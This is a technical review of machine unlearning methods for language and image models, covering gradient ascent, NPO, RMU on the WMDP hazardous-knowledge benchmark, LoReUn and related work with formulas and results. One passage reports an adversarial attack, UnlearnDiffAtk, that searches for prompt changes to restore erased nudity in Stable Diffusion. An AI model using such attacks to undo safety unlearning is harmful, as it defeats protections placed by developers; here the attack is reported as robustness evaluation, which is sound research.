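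More recent tests show that unlearning can badly damage knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, measured the model after five passes through a 10% forget set. On questions about authors it was supposed to remember, its answers scored 0.18 out of 100 for overlap with the correct wording, and it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.06%.

### Adding a retain term

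The usual remedy is to add a loss on retained text, as in the general objective L_forget + α · L_retain. Maini and colleagues tried two versions. One trains the model on correct answers about retained authors while running gradient ascent on answers about the authors to be forgotten. The other penalises any change from the original model's next-token probabilities on retained text.

Methods with a retain term did better than gradient ascent alone, but their combined loss still has no minimum, because the retain loss can't go below zero while the gradient ascent term can fall without limit. In Zhang and colleagues' test on the 1% task, gradient ascent with a retain term also peaked at the sixth update and then declined drastically.

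Even a method with a retain term did the most damage to material close to what it removed. When Maini and colleagues used such a method to make a model forget 5% of a set of invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors suffered less, and its answers about world facts barely changed. Developers who test only general knowledge could miss most of this damage.

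A developer can also avoid gradient ascent by training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. This gives the loss a definite target, but Zhang and colleagues found that such models also tend to answer "I don't know" to questions about common-sense facts. A model retrained without the data would also behave differently, since it would usually guess.

### Negative Preference Optimization

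Zhang and colleagues start from a method for training chatbots called direct preference optimization (DPO). Its data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Let p_w and p_l be the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and let "ref" mark their values under the original model. The loss is

L_DPO = −(1/b) · E log σ( b · log(p_w / p_w,ref) − b · log(p_l / p_l,ref) ).

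Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), E is the average over the data, and b is a constant set by the developer. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

In unlearning there is text to reject but nothing to prefer in its place. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the preferred answer, double the remaining expression and write p for the probability of the forget text. The result is Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO:

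L_NPO = −(2/b) · E log σ( −b · log(p / p_ref) ) = (2/b) · E log( 1 + (p / p_ref)^b ).

As p falls towards zero, this loss falls towards zero and can go no lower. Differentiating gives

gradient of L_NPO = E[ 2p^b / (p^b + p_ref^b) · ∇log p ].

Gradient ascent uses the same formula without the fraction, so NPO is gradient ascent with a multiplier on each text. At the start, p equals p_ref, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods take the same step. The multiplier shrinks as the model forgets the text, which weakens NPO's updates. With b = 1, the multiplier is 2 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67, once the text's probability has fallen to half its original value, and 2 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18, at a tenth.

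The multiplier is an example weight that starts at its full value and shrinks as the model forgets the text, so a text the model forgets quickly soon has little effect on training. Calculating the weight requires only the probability the model assigns to the text before and during unlearning.

The constant b sets how early the easing begins. As b approaches zero, the multiplier stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The choice of b matters most for long texts, because p is the probability of the whole text. If each of 50 tokens loses a tenth of its probability, p falls to about 0.5% of its original value. With b = 1, the multiplier is then about 0.01, so NPO has almost stopped even though each token's probability has barely changed. With b = 0.1, the multiplier is still about 0.74.

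Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the same simple setting where gradient ascent moves away from the original model at a steady rate, NPO's distance from that model grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. On TOFU, NPO and its variants were the only methods to pass the 0.05 threshold when forgetting 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term passed while largely preserving utility. These comparisons use each method's best point during training, which favours gradient ascent because it hides the later collapse. With a more heavily weighted retain term, NPO passed even when forgetting 90% of the authors, with utility above 0.55.

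The retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 on the 10% task, forget quality rose, but it fell when they raised the weight to 5. They suspect that the term preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the facts, so the output is close to what a retrained model would produce.

NPO has done less well in later tests. When Zhou and colleagues used it to forget 5% of the authors, utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. NPO's multiplier depends only on the forget text, so it can't slow the unlearning when the model starts losing knowledge it should keep. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a model can make a token less likely by raising the scores of all the other tokens, which distorts its language overall. Their method lowers the scores of the unwanted words directly. It also keeps training the model on the general words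 in the same answer, because the model forgot those too when unlearning only skipped them.

Easing off may also reduce how much the model forgets. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares the two methods on TOFU and finds that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly. A developer removing a private person's address might accept slightly weaker removal to keep the model usable. The choice is harder with hazardous knowledge, because even a small remainder could help an attacker.

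### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

All the methods above change the probabilities of the model's outputs. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, targets the model's internal computation instead. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. RMU is designed to make these activations useless when the text is hazardous.

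The developer first picks a random direction u, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout training. Let M_new(t) be the activations for token t at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and M_old(t) those of a frozen copy of the original. The two losses, averaged over tokens, are

L_forget = average of ‖M_new(t) − c · u‖² on hazardous text,

L_retain = average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² on ordinary text.

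Training minimises L_forget + α · L_retain. The first loss pushes the activations for every hazardous token towards the same point, c · u, whatever the token means. The constant c sets that point far from zero because Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations from an early layer. The second loss holds the activations steady on ordinary text. The first loss is a squared distance with a minimum at zero, so RMU has a definite target, unlike gradient ascent, which can continue indefinitely. RMU is also fairly efficient for large models, since it changes parameters in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

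Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from papers they had used to write the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity forget set from relevant passages on the code-sharing site GitHub. RMU never trained on the questions themselves, so a lower score means that forgetting carried over from the texts to questions about them, though in biology the texts and questions are closely related. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to general abilities.

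They had also collected harmless biology and cybersecurity texts for the retain set. RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because training on closely related texts could reteach the model what it had been made to forget. As a result, the retain set did little to preserve the model's knowledge of the subjects closest to the hazardous ones.

### What RMU achieved on WMDP

The original 2024 results were much better than those of earlier methods. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after RMU. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

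| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU removed about 84% of Zephyr-7B's biology score above random guessing. SCRUB, the best of the three older methods in the comparison, reduced the biology score only to 43.8 and lowered MMLU to 51.2. It also cut the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 7.33 to 1.43, while RMU lowered it only to 7.10.

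The small drop in MMLU makes the side effects look milder than they were. Li and colleagues found that the model largely retained its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. MMLU averages scores across 57 subjects, so if two of them each fell by 30 points, the average would drop by only about one point. As in TOFU, the knowledge closest to the forget set suffered most.

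A model that lacks the knowledge would score near 25%, but so would one whose internal processing breaks down when the topic comes up. Li and colleagues compare RMU with the original model and with other unlearning methods, but not with a model trained without the hazardous papers. Such a model would presumably still write fluently about viruses and get the details wrong. When they tried to extract hazardous answers from a model unlearned with an early version of RMU, they got gibberish. They also say that unlearning on WMDP does not address relearning, where someone trains an open model on the material again.

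### Results from 2025 and 2026

RMU left Zephyr-7B only about six points above guessing in biology and three in cybersecurity, so later methods have little room to improve on those scores. Much of the newer work keeps RMU's basic idea and changes where it pushes the activations. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that scales the target's length to that of each text's original activations. With a fixed c, the same target may change some texts' activations much more than others'. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU pushes all features of the activations indiscriminately, even though harmful and harmless knowledge overlap there, and proposes a more selective push.

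*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for changing the parameters in ways nobody can interpret. Its own method uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations down into features that people can often interpret, and then overrides the features linked to hazardous biology.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one associated with truthful answers, on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. The models still forgot the targeted knowledge, and they also became more truthful on a separate test. A related method, RAd, increased truthfulness more, with comparable results on WMDP and MMLU. Unlearning can therefore change behaviour unrelated to the forgotten subject, and WMDP scores alone wouldn't reveal the change.

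The clearest recent comparison between NPO and RMU comes from privacy and copyright tests. Niu and colleagues measure a "sacrifice rate", the loss of retained performance relative to the forgetting achieved, so lower is better. When the model forgot 10% of the authors in TOFU, NPO's rate was 31.69, based on the wording of the model's answers. RMU's rate was about 21.6, calculated from the difference they report. Weighting the forget examples using data attribution, which estimates how much each one contributes to retained knowledge, lowered NPO's rate to 14.32.

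The same combination retained more knowledge than RMU on MUSE's news articles, scoring 50.0 against 43.1, but its privacy leakage score was 13.7 points worse than that of the best existing method on that measure. The ranking may not hold for weapons knowledge, because Li and colleagues designed RMU to remove a whole field of knowledge, while in TOFU a model must forget a few people and remember others very much like them.

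## Using each example's loss to decide how hard to forget it

NPO weights a forget text by how far the model has already forgotten it. LoReUn (loss-based reweighting for unlearning; Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the forget examples with one another and puts the most weight on those with the lowest loss. With LoReUn, the developer keeps an existing method, such as SalUn or gradient ascent, and changes only how much each example counts in that method's forget term.

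Li and colleagues presented an early version of LoReUn at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop on safe generative AI and released a longer paper in July 2025. No independent replication appears to have come out since, so nearly all the evidence for the method comes from them.

### What survives unlearning

Li and colleagues first examined which examples resist unlearning. They applied several unlearning methods to an image classifier and counted each picture it was meant to forget as forgotten if the classifier then got it wrong. The pictures it still got right had lower losses on the original model, on average, than the forgotten ones.

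They also built two forget sets from CIFAR-10, one from the 10% of pictures with the highest losses and one from pictures with the lowest. Unlearning went clearly worse on the low-loss set. When SalUn removed object classes from Stable Diffusion, the classes with lower average loss also tended to leave more recognisable images behind. Li and colleagues hypothesise that a low loss means the model has learned the example well, which makes it harder to remove.

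A correct answer, however, is poor evidence that unlearning failed. When Li and colleagues retrained a classifier without a random tenth of CIFAR-10, it still classified 94.5% of the missing pictures correctly, because it had learned from the other pictures what a truck, for example, looks like. Exact unlearning would therefore leave most of the "survivors" correctly classified too, especially typical pictures with a low loss.

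Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that for most methods, the easiest pictures to unlearn are those the model barely memorised, which it also tends to classify most confidently. The two papers disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Li and colleagues call a picture hard if the model keeps getting it right, whereas Zhao and colleagues measure how far the unlearned model is from a retrained one. The second definition suits a person who wants their data deleted. A developer who wants a model to stop drawing nude people may care more about the first, because resembling a retrained model doesn't help much if the model still draws them.

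### Why gradient ascent is slow on well-learned examples

The mathematics of gradient ascent gives a good reason to expect Li and colleagues' pattern. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct class's score is proportional in size to 1 − p, so it is fifty times as large for a picture with p = 0.5 as for one with p = 0.99. The same factor makes gradient ascent speed up as a language model forgets.

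Gradient ascent therefore acts first on the pictures the model had learned least well, and their share of each update grows as training goes on. After only a few epochs (passes through the data), the loss on the best-learned pictures may have barely changed.

The same reasoning fails for random labelling, which trains the model towards a wrong class with probability p′. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, give the two gradients that matter here:

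size of the gradient on the correct class's score = p,

size of the gradient on the wrong class's score = 1 − p′.

At p = 0.99, both are close to 1. Random labelling already pushes hardest on the pictures the model knows best, so a weak gradient can't be why the model fails to forget them. The retain term is a likelier reason. While the forget term trains the model to label one truck a frog, the retain term keeps training it on thousands of other trucks with the right label, and a typical truck closely resembles many of them.

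Random labelling for diffusion models breaks the link between loss and gradient size in another way. Its gradient depends on how much the model's predictions under the harmful and harmless prompts differ, so a picture can have a low diffusion loss, meaning that the model predicts its noise accurately, and still produce a large gradient. The mathematical argument for LoReUn is therefore good for gradient ascent, but the case for using it with random labelling and SalUn has to rest on experiments.

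### The weight

LoReUn gives each forget example a weight that falls exponentially with its loss, and then divides by the total for the batch:

w_i = exp(−loss_i / τ),

w′_i = w_i / Σ_j w_j.

The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the weights differ. The full objective is

L(θ) = Σ_i w′_i · L_forget(example i) + α · L_retain(θ),

with the sum running over the forget examples in the batch. Here is what happens to three pictures with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0:

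| Loss | Probability of the correct class | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Equal weighting would give each picture a weight of 0.33. Under gradient ascent, the size of each picture's push at the output is its weight times 1 − p, so with equal weights the third picture gets about nine times the push of the first. LoReUn's weights nearly cancel this imbalance at τ = 1, where the ratio falls to about 1.4, but at τ = 10 it is still about 7.5. Under random labelling with equal weights, the push on the correct class's score is instead about seven times as strong for the first picture as for the third, and LoReUn raises this to about 45 times at τ = 1.

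One version, called static, calculates the weights once, from losses on the original model. The other, called dynamic, recalculates them at every step using the current model, so a picture loses weight as its loss rises, and pictures whose loss rises more slowly gain weight. This adds little computation because the training step already runs the model on those pictures.

The dynamic version of LoReUn is closely related to NPO. Cross-entropy loss is −log p, so LoReUn's weight before normalisation is p^(1/τ), and NPO's multiplier also depends on a power of p. However, NPO compares each text's probability with its starting value and reduces the total push as forgetting proceeds. LoReUn's weights always add up to 1, so if the model has forgotten every picture in a batch equally well, they all get equal weight and gradient ascent continues at full strength. LoReUn therefore redistributes the forgetting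 within a batch, and the developer still needs a retain term or a stopping rule to limit it.

Batch size also matters, because the weights are normalised within each batch. In a batch of one, the weight is always 1, so the weighting has no effect. Li and colleagues found that the dynamic version forgot better with larger batches, and they used batches of 256 pictures for classifiers. For Stable Diffusion they used batches of eight, where a picture's weight depends heavily on the other seven.

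### Correcting for the noise level

For diffusion models, Li and colleagues use the ordinary diffusion loss, which depends heavily on the amount of noise added to the picture. Predicting the noise is easy when the input is almost pure noise, but when there is only a little, the model has to separate it from the picture's fine detail, and the error is larger. Each picture in a training batch gets a random noise level, so differences in raw loss would mostly reflect differences in noise level.

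The correction is to divide each picture's loss by the average loss of forget pictures on the original model at the same noise level:

corrected loss = loss of this picture at level t / average original loss at level t.

Suppose picture A gets light noise and has a loss of 0.16, where the average loss at that noise level is 0.20. Picture B gets heavy noise and has a loss of 0.012, where the average is 0.010. B looks far better learned if we compare the raw losses. Dividing by the averages gives corrected losses of 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so at τ = 1 the weights are about 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

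Calculating the averages in full for 1,000 forget pictures at 1,000 noise levels would take 1,000,000 evaluations of the original model. Li and colleagues instead use 50 pictures at 10 noise levels, which takes 500 evaluations, and fit an exponential curve to the results. The curve closely matched the true averages. The method also needs each picture's own loss. In the dynamic version, this takes almost no extra computation because SalUn already predicts the noise in every forget picture with its original prompt. Nudity removal took 8.31 minutes with LoReUn and 8.06 minutes without it.

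The correction doesn't account for how simple an image is. A photograph of a plain wall has little detail to mistake for noise, so its loss can be low even if the model never saw it in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may influence loss values. One remedy would be to compare the loss with that of a model trained on different data, but this requires a second model.

More recent papers unlearn only at certain noise levels. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) restricts unlearning to selected noise levels and image frequencies. *SPARE* (2026) finds the useful levels by switching the prompt partway through image generation. After a certain point, switching no longer changes which concept appears in the picture, so there is little reason to train on later noise levels. LoReUn instead samples all noise levels and only corrects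 for the differences between them.

### Two ways of scoring a classifier

LoReUn's most controlled tests use classifiers, because Li and colleagues could retrain them for comparison. They report accuracy on forgotten, retained and new pictures, and two other common measures.

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether an example was in a model's training data, usually from the model's loss or confidence on it. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe as common in unlearning research, the tester trains a simple classifier to distinguish retained pictures from test pictures, runs it on the forget set and reports the share it classifies as unseen. The ideal score is that of a model retrained without the forget set, which can be far below 100%. In Li and colleagues' test on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures, it was 13.03%, so the attack wrongly classified about 87% of the pictures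 as training data. Because the attack is a weak detector in this setting, matching the retrained model's score is only modest evidence that the influence of the data has gone.

The "tug-of-war" score comes from Zhao and colleagues. Let d_f, d_r and d_t be the absolute differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set and the test set. Then

tug-of-war = (1 − d_f) · (1 − d_r) · (1 − d_t).

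A perfect match with the retrained model scores 1, which Li and colleagues write as 100. SalUn, for example, differed from the retrained model by 3.05, 0.18 and 0.08 percentage points, so its score was 0.9695 × 0.9982 × 0.9992, or 96.70 on their scale. Because the score multiplies the three terms, a method can't make up for poor performance on the retain set by forgetting well. The score leaves out membership inference, which is included in the "average gap", the mean distance from the retrained model on four measures.

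### Results on classifiers

The main experiment used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 in ten runs. Li and colleagues added LoReUn to random labelling, to SalUn, and to gradient ascent with a retain term, both with and without SalUn's mask. Unlearning took about two and a half minutes, compared with 42 minutes for retraining. Each cell below gives results for the original method, static LoReUn and dynamic LoReUn, in that order.

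| Method | Average gap (lower is better) | Tug-of-war (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 1.39 / 1.33 / 1.27 | 96.88 / 96.68 / 96.77 |
| SalUn | 1.40 / 1.37 / 1.33 | 96.70 / 96.60 / 96.61 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 1.29 / 1.11 / 1.05 | 99.12 / 98.80 / 99.13 |
| The same with SalUn's mask | 1.32 / 1.07 / 0.99 | 98.97 / 98.71 / 99.34 |

The average gap shrank in all eight comparisons, but the tug-of-war score fell in six of them. With SalUn, the whole improvement in the average gap came from the membership inference attack. Dynamic LoReUn changed accuracy on the forget set from 97.56% to 97.55%, and its accuracy on retained and new pictures was slightly further from the retrained model's. The gap on the attack fell from 2.28 points to 1.90, but the attack's scores had standard deviations of 0.80 and 1.09 between runs, so the difference of 0.38 could easily be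 due to chance. The gains with gradient ascent are larger, which is consistent with the argument about gradients.

LoReUn did better at removing a whole class. SalUn's average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.05 with the static version and 0.06 with the dynamic one, though it was already tiny. Its tug-of-war score rose from 99.13 to 99.81 and 99.75, respectively. LoReUn also made forgetting steadier, which may be more useful because a developer who doesn't know when to stop has less to lose from stopping at the wrong epoch. With random labelling or SalUn alone, the share of forgotten pictures that the model still got right fluctuated from one epoch to the next, but with LoReUn it stayed close to zero.

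LoReUn also helped gradient ascent without any retained data, though not enough to make it usable. Removing a class with gradient ascent alone left accuracy on the retained pictures at 51.45%, and adding LoReUn raised it to 60.17%.

Results on other datasets vary a lot. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, dynamic LoReUn more than halved the average gap of random labelling, from 4.31 to 2.00, but barely changed SalUn's, from 5.36 to 5.07. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 somewhat larger pictures, it reduced SalUn's gap from 8.52 to 6.25 and raised its tug-of-war score from 77.48 to 82.42. Most of that gain came from better accuracy on retained and new pictures. SalUn alone had forgotten too much, and adding LoReUn made it forget slightly less.

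On CIFAR-100, LoReUn may have worsened over-forgetting. Random labelling alone left accuracy on the forget set 6.58 points above the retrained model's, and adding static LoReUn cut the gap to 0.24 points. But the attack classified 86% of the forgotten pictures as unseen after random labelling and 90% after LoReUn was added, compared with 51% for the retrained model. So the unlearned model classified about as many forgotten pictures correctly as the retrained model, but was probably much less confident about them. Yu and colleagues find the same kind of over-forgetting in SalUn, which in several settings gave forgotten pictures lower probabilities for their correct class than a retrained model did.

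### Choosing the temperature

The results depend heavily on τ, and lowering it concentrates the weight on low-loss pictures. When Li and colleagues did this for random labelling and SalUn, forgetting hardly changed, but accuracy on retained and new pictures dropped sharply. This fits the gradients above, since random labelling already produces large gradients for confident predictions and a low τ gives them more weight. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that relabelling methods tend to over-forget barely memorised pictures. A typical picture resembles many retained ones, so training the model to misclassify it is likely to reduce accuracy on those too.

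With gradient ascent plus a retain term, by contrast, accuracy on all three sets rose as τ fell, and the tug-of-war score peaked at τ = 10. At that setting, though, a picture with a loss of 2.0 gets 82% of the weight of a picture with a loss of zero. The original CIFAR-10 classifier presumably gets nearly all its training pictures right, with losses close to zero, so the static version must weight most of them almost equally. The dynamic version can vary the weights more because losses spread out during unlearning.

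Measuring earlier in training could separate the examples better. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) describes measures that average the model's confidence over all training epochs. These can distinguish a picture the model learned right away from one learned near the end, even if both finish with the same loss. The developer has to record them while the model trains, whereas LoReUn needs only the finished model.

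Computing the tug-of-war score requires a retrained model, which a developer using approximate unlearning doesn't have. Li and colleagues say that LoReUn needs careful tuning and suggest automating the choice of τ. Until someone does, a developer would have to choose τ on a small model and hope that the value carries over.

### Results on image generators

Li and colleagues first removed classes one at a time from a DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), an early and simple kind of diffusion model, trained on CIFAR-10. After SalUn, a classifier still recognised the removed class in 0.30% of the pictures generated for it, averaged over the ten classes. The figure was 0.20% with static LoReUn and 0.22% with dynamic LoReUn. The published rates for individual classes are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits 500 pictures per class, so SalUn and dynamic LoReUn would differ by four pictures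 in 5,000. Image quality improved more clearly, with FID on the other classes falling from 24.02 with SalUn to 23.40 with static LoReUn and 23.27 with dynamic LoReUn.

They also retrained this model. A classifier then recognised the removed class in 5.36% of its pictures on average, and in 24.40% when the removed class was cats. The retrained model's FID was 24.46. In this test, SalUn was closer than LoReUn to the retrained model, and so to exact unlearning, on both measures, although LoReUn produced better pictures.

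Li and colleagues next tested removing each of the ten classes in Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, from Stable Diffusion. Both versions of LoReUn reduced recognition of the removed class to zero, compared with 0.18% for SalUn and 0.60% for ESD. They took the SalUn and ESD figures from Fan and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those methods. Average FID was 1.22 for SalUn, 1.29 for static LoReUn and 1.06 for dynamic LoReUn. Nearly half of the dynamic version's advantage over SalUn came from one class, the tench (a fish), and SalUn had the better FID for churches, garbage trucks and parachutes.

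Li and colleagues used unlearning to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated images from the 931 I2P prompts in the "sexual" category. For every body part the researchers counted, NudeNet flagged fewer images from LoReUn than from SalUn, ESD or Forget-Me-Not. It detected no buttocks or male or female genitalia in images from the dynamic version of LoReUn. In one example they show, SalUn left out the person while LoReUn kept one, but they don't report how often this happened.

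LoReUn's general image quality was about the same as SalUn's. On 1,000 COCO captions, FID was 48.26 for LoReUn, 48.51 for SalUn and 41.71 for ESD, so ESD did the least damage by this measure. These scores are much higher than the scores of around 14 that Gandikota and colleagues reported, partly because FID is higher when it is computed from fewer images.

LoReUn's definition of difficulty makes most sense for this use, because the developer wants the model to fail on nude pictures, including the typical ones it would otherwise draw well. But Li and colleagues use the same kind of generated forget set as Fan and colleagues, so the experiment doesn't test whether LoReUn can remove a memorised photograph.

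### The test under attack

Li and colleagues also ran UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the model's parameters to search for prompt changes that bring back the erased content. Without the attack, the LoReUn model produced nudity for 0.70% of the prompts, compared with 20.42% for ESD. With the attack, the rates were 27.46% for LoReUn, 28.87% for SalUn and 76.05% for ESD.

All of these percentages match whole numbers out of 142, the size of the nudity subset of I2P that other papers use. If so, the attack raised the number of prompts that produced nudity from one to 39 for LoReUn, compared with 41 for SalUn under the same attack. A difference of two prompts is too small to show that LoReUn is more robust than SalUn. Both are much more robust than ESD, but most of LoReUn's advantage over ESD must come from SalUn, since LoReUn only adds weights to it. The attack also shows that the unlearned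 model can still produce nude images when someone searches for the right words.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and developers have since built image generators with different architectures and text encoders. Li and colleagues didn't test LoReUn on any of those, or on language models.

### Weighting towards a target

Work on language models gives some independent support for the general idea. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (ICML 2025) compares two reasons for giving a piece of text more weight: the model hasn't yet forgotten it enough (saturation), or it has the most influence on reducing the loss (importance). Weighting by saturation typically gives less weight to text that the model finds unlikely, as LoReUn does. It improved unlearning more than weighting by importance, and combining the two could help further.

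LoReUn can rank the examples in a batch, but its weights contain no information about when any of them has been forgotten enough. Yu and colleagues add this in *FaLW*, a method for classifiers published at ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference. They estimate how confident the current model is on pictures of the same class that it has never seen. If those confidences have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a forget picture with confidence p gets the weight

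z = (p − μ) / σ,

w = 1 + sign(z) · tanh(|z|)^(1/B).

B is larger for classes with few pictures in the forget set, so their weights change more sharply with p. With B = 1, μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2, a picture at p = 0.9 has a weight of about 1.9, and one at 0.6 has a weight of 1. At 0.3 the weight is only about 0.1, so forgetting nearly stops for a picture that the model already handles worse than an unseen one.

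Yu and colleagues designed this method for uneven forget sets, such as the history of a customer who bought mostly shoes. When they removed 30% of CIFAR-100, spread evenly over the classes, the method reduced SalUn's average gap from 1.55 to 0.68. With the most uneven forget set, it reduced the gap from 2.29 to 1.30. They didn't compare their method with LoReUn, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from having a target and how much from weighting the examples at all.

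The method needs held-out pictures of every class throughout unlearning, which Yu and colleagues name as its main limitation. Its target would also be wrong for nudity. A forget picture would count as forgotten once the model treated it like an unseen picture of a nude person, but a model can be very good at drawing nude people it has never seen.

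## Memorisation and overlap as measures of what is hard to forget

A standard definition of memorisation, which Vitaly Feldman published in 2020, is also based on how well a model handles an example it has never seen. Zhao and colleagues use this definition to predict how hard a picture will be to unlearn. They also measure entanglement, or how closely the forget and retain sets mix inside the model.

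### Memorisation

For a labelled picture i in a training set D, the memorisation score is

mem(i) = P(correct on i | trained on D) − P(correct on i | trained on D without i).

Each probability is the share of training runs, with different random seeds, that produce a model whose answer matches the picture's label. Suppose that models trained on two pictures always give the labels of both. One is an ordinary truck. Models trained without it still label it correctly 98% of the time, so its score is 0.02. The other is a truck mislabelled as a frog. Models trained without it almost never answer "frog", so its score is close to 1. Pictures with high scores are generally atypical or mislabelled, because the rest of the data doesn't help the model predict their labels.

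If a picture's score is near zero, the original model already responds to it much as a retrained model would, so unlearning has little to change. To test this, Zhao and colleagues made three forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures each: those with the lowest scores, those with scores closest to 0.5 and those with the highest. The table gives tug-of-war scores, where 1 is a perfect match with the retrained model's accuracy.

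| Method | Low memorisation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| Random labelling | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |

On the least memorised pictures, leaving the model unchanged worked better than any unlearning method. Most methods got worse as memorisation rose, but random labelling and SalUn did best on the most memorised pictures. Both train the model to give wrong answers, which matches a retrained model on highly memorised pictures because it gets most of them wrong too. A retrained model gets typical pictures right, so the two methods forget too much on those.

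### Entanglement

Entanglement depends on each picture's embedding φ, the list of numbers that a classifier computes just before its final layer. Pictures that the model treats as similar have similar embeddings. With μ_R, μ_F and μ for the average embeddings of the retain set, the forget set and all the training data, the score is

entanglement = (average of ‖φ − μ_R‖² over the retain set + average of ‖φ − μ_F‖² over the forget set) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²).

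The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own centre, and the denominator measures how far those centres lie from the overall centre. The score is high when two widely spread sets have nearly the same centre. Zhao and colleagues expected high entanglement to make unlearning harder, because changing the model's answer for one picture would also change its answers for nearby retained pictures.

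They varied entanglement by ranking the pictures by distance from the overall centre and taking 3,000 from different parts of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the resulting forget sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one, though by very different amounts. SCRUB's tug-of-war score fell only from 0.944 to 0.920, while random labelling's fell from 0.767 to 0.443.

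This experiment doesn't isolate entanglement, because the average memorisation score also rose, from 0.08 in the least entangled forget set to 0.39 in the most entangled. The original model's tug-of-war score fell from 0.944 to 0.759 without any unlearning, which collateral forgetting can't explain. SalUn's score fell mainly because it got only 41% of the most entangled forget pictures right, compared with 77% for the retrained model. Its accuracy on retained pictures was 91.4% with the least entangled forget set and almost 100% with the most entangled, so collateral forgetting, the expected explanation, doesn't account for SalUn's fall either.

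The formula also makes different kinds of forget set hard to compare. The sets that Zhao and colleagues chose by memorisation had entanglement scores between 14,737 and 32,786 on CIFAR-10, at least nine times the score of their "high entanglement" set. They conclude that memorisation and entanglement are distinct. But any forget set spread evenly over all the classes has a centre close to the overall centre, so its score is very high even if each forget picture is far from every retained one.

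### Splitting the forget set

A real forget set usually contains both typical and memorised examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose RUM (Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm), which divides the forget set by memorisation score and unlearns the parts one after another, using a method suited to each. Parts not yet unlearned count as retained data.

The forget set used to test RUM contained 1,000 pictures with low memorisation scores, 1,000 with medium scores and 1,000 with high scores. A control split the same set into three random parts. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored 0.731 when it unlearned everything at once, 0.727 with random parts and 0.887 with parts sorted by memorisation. For gradient ascent with a retain term, the corresponding results were 0.802, 0.632 and 0.879. Random splitting didn't help, so the gain must come from grouping pictures with similar memorisation scores. SalUn's first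 step still removed too much information about the typical pictures, but the later steps reversed the damage.

The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorised pictures alone, fine-tuning on the retain set for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorised group. On CIFAR-100, gradient ascent with a retain term worked best for all three groups, so mixing methods brought no further gain, but splitting the pictures into groups still raised its score from 0.861 to 0.921.

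These scores probably overstate how well RUM would work in practice, because Zhao and colleagues tuned each step until the model's accuracy closely matched that of a retrained model, and a developer wouldn't have a retrained model to compare against. They also note that the vast majority of training examples are barely memorised. For a typical deletion request, RUM's best recipe would therefore leave most of the data in the model without trying to remove it, and a company might struggle to convince a regulator that this counts as deletion.

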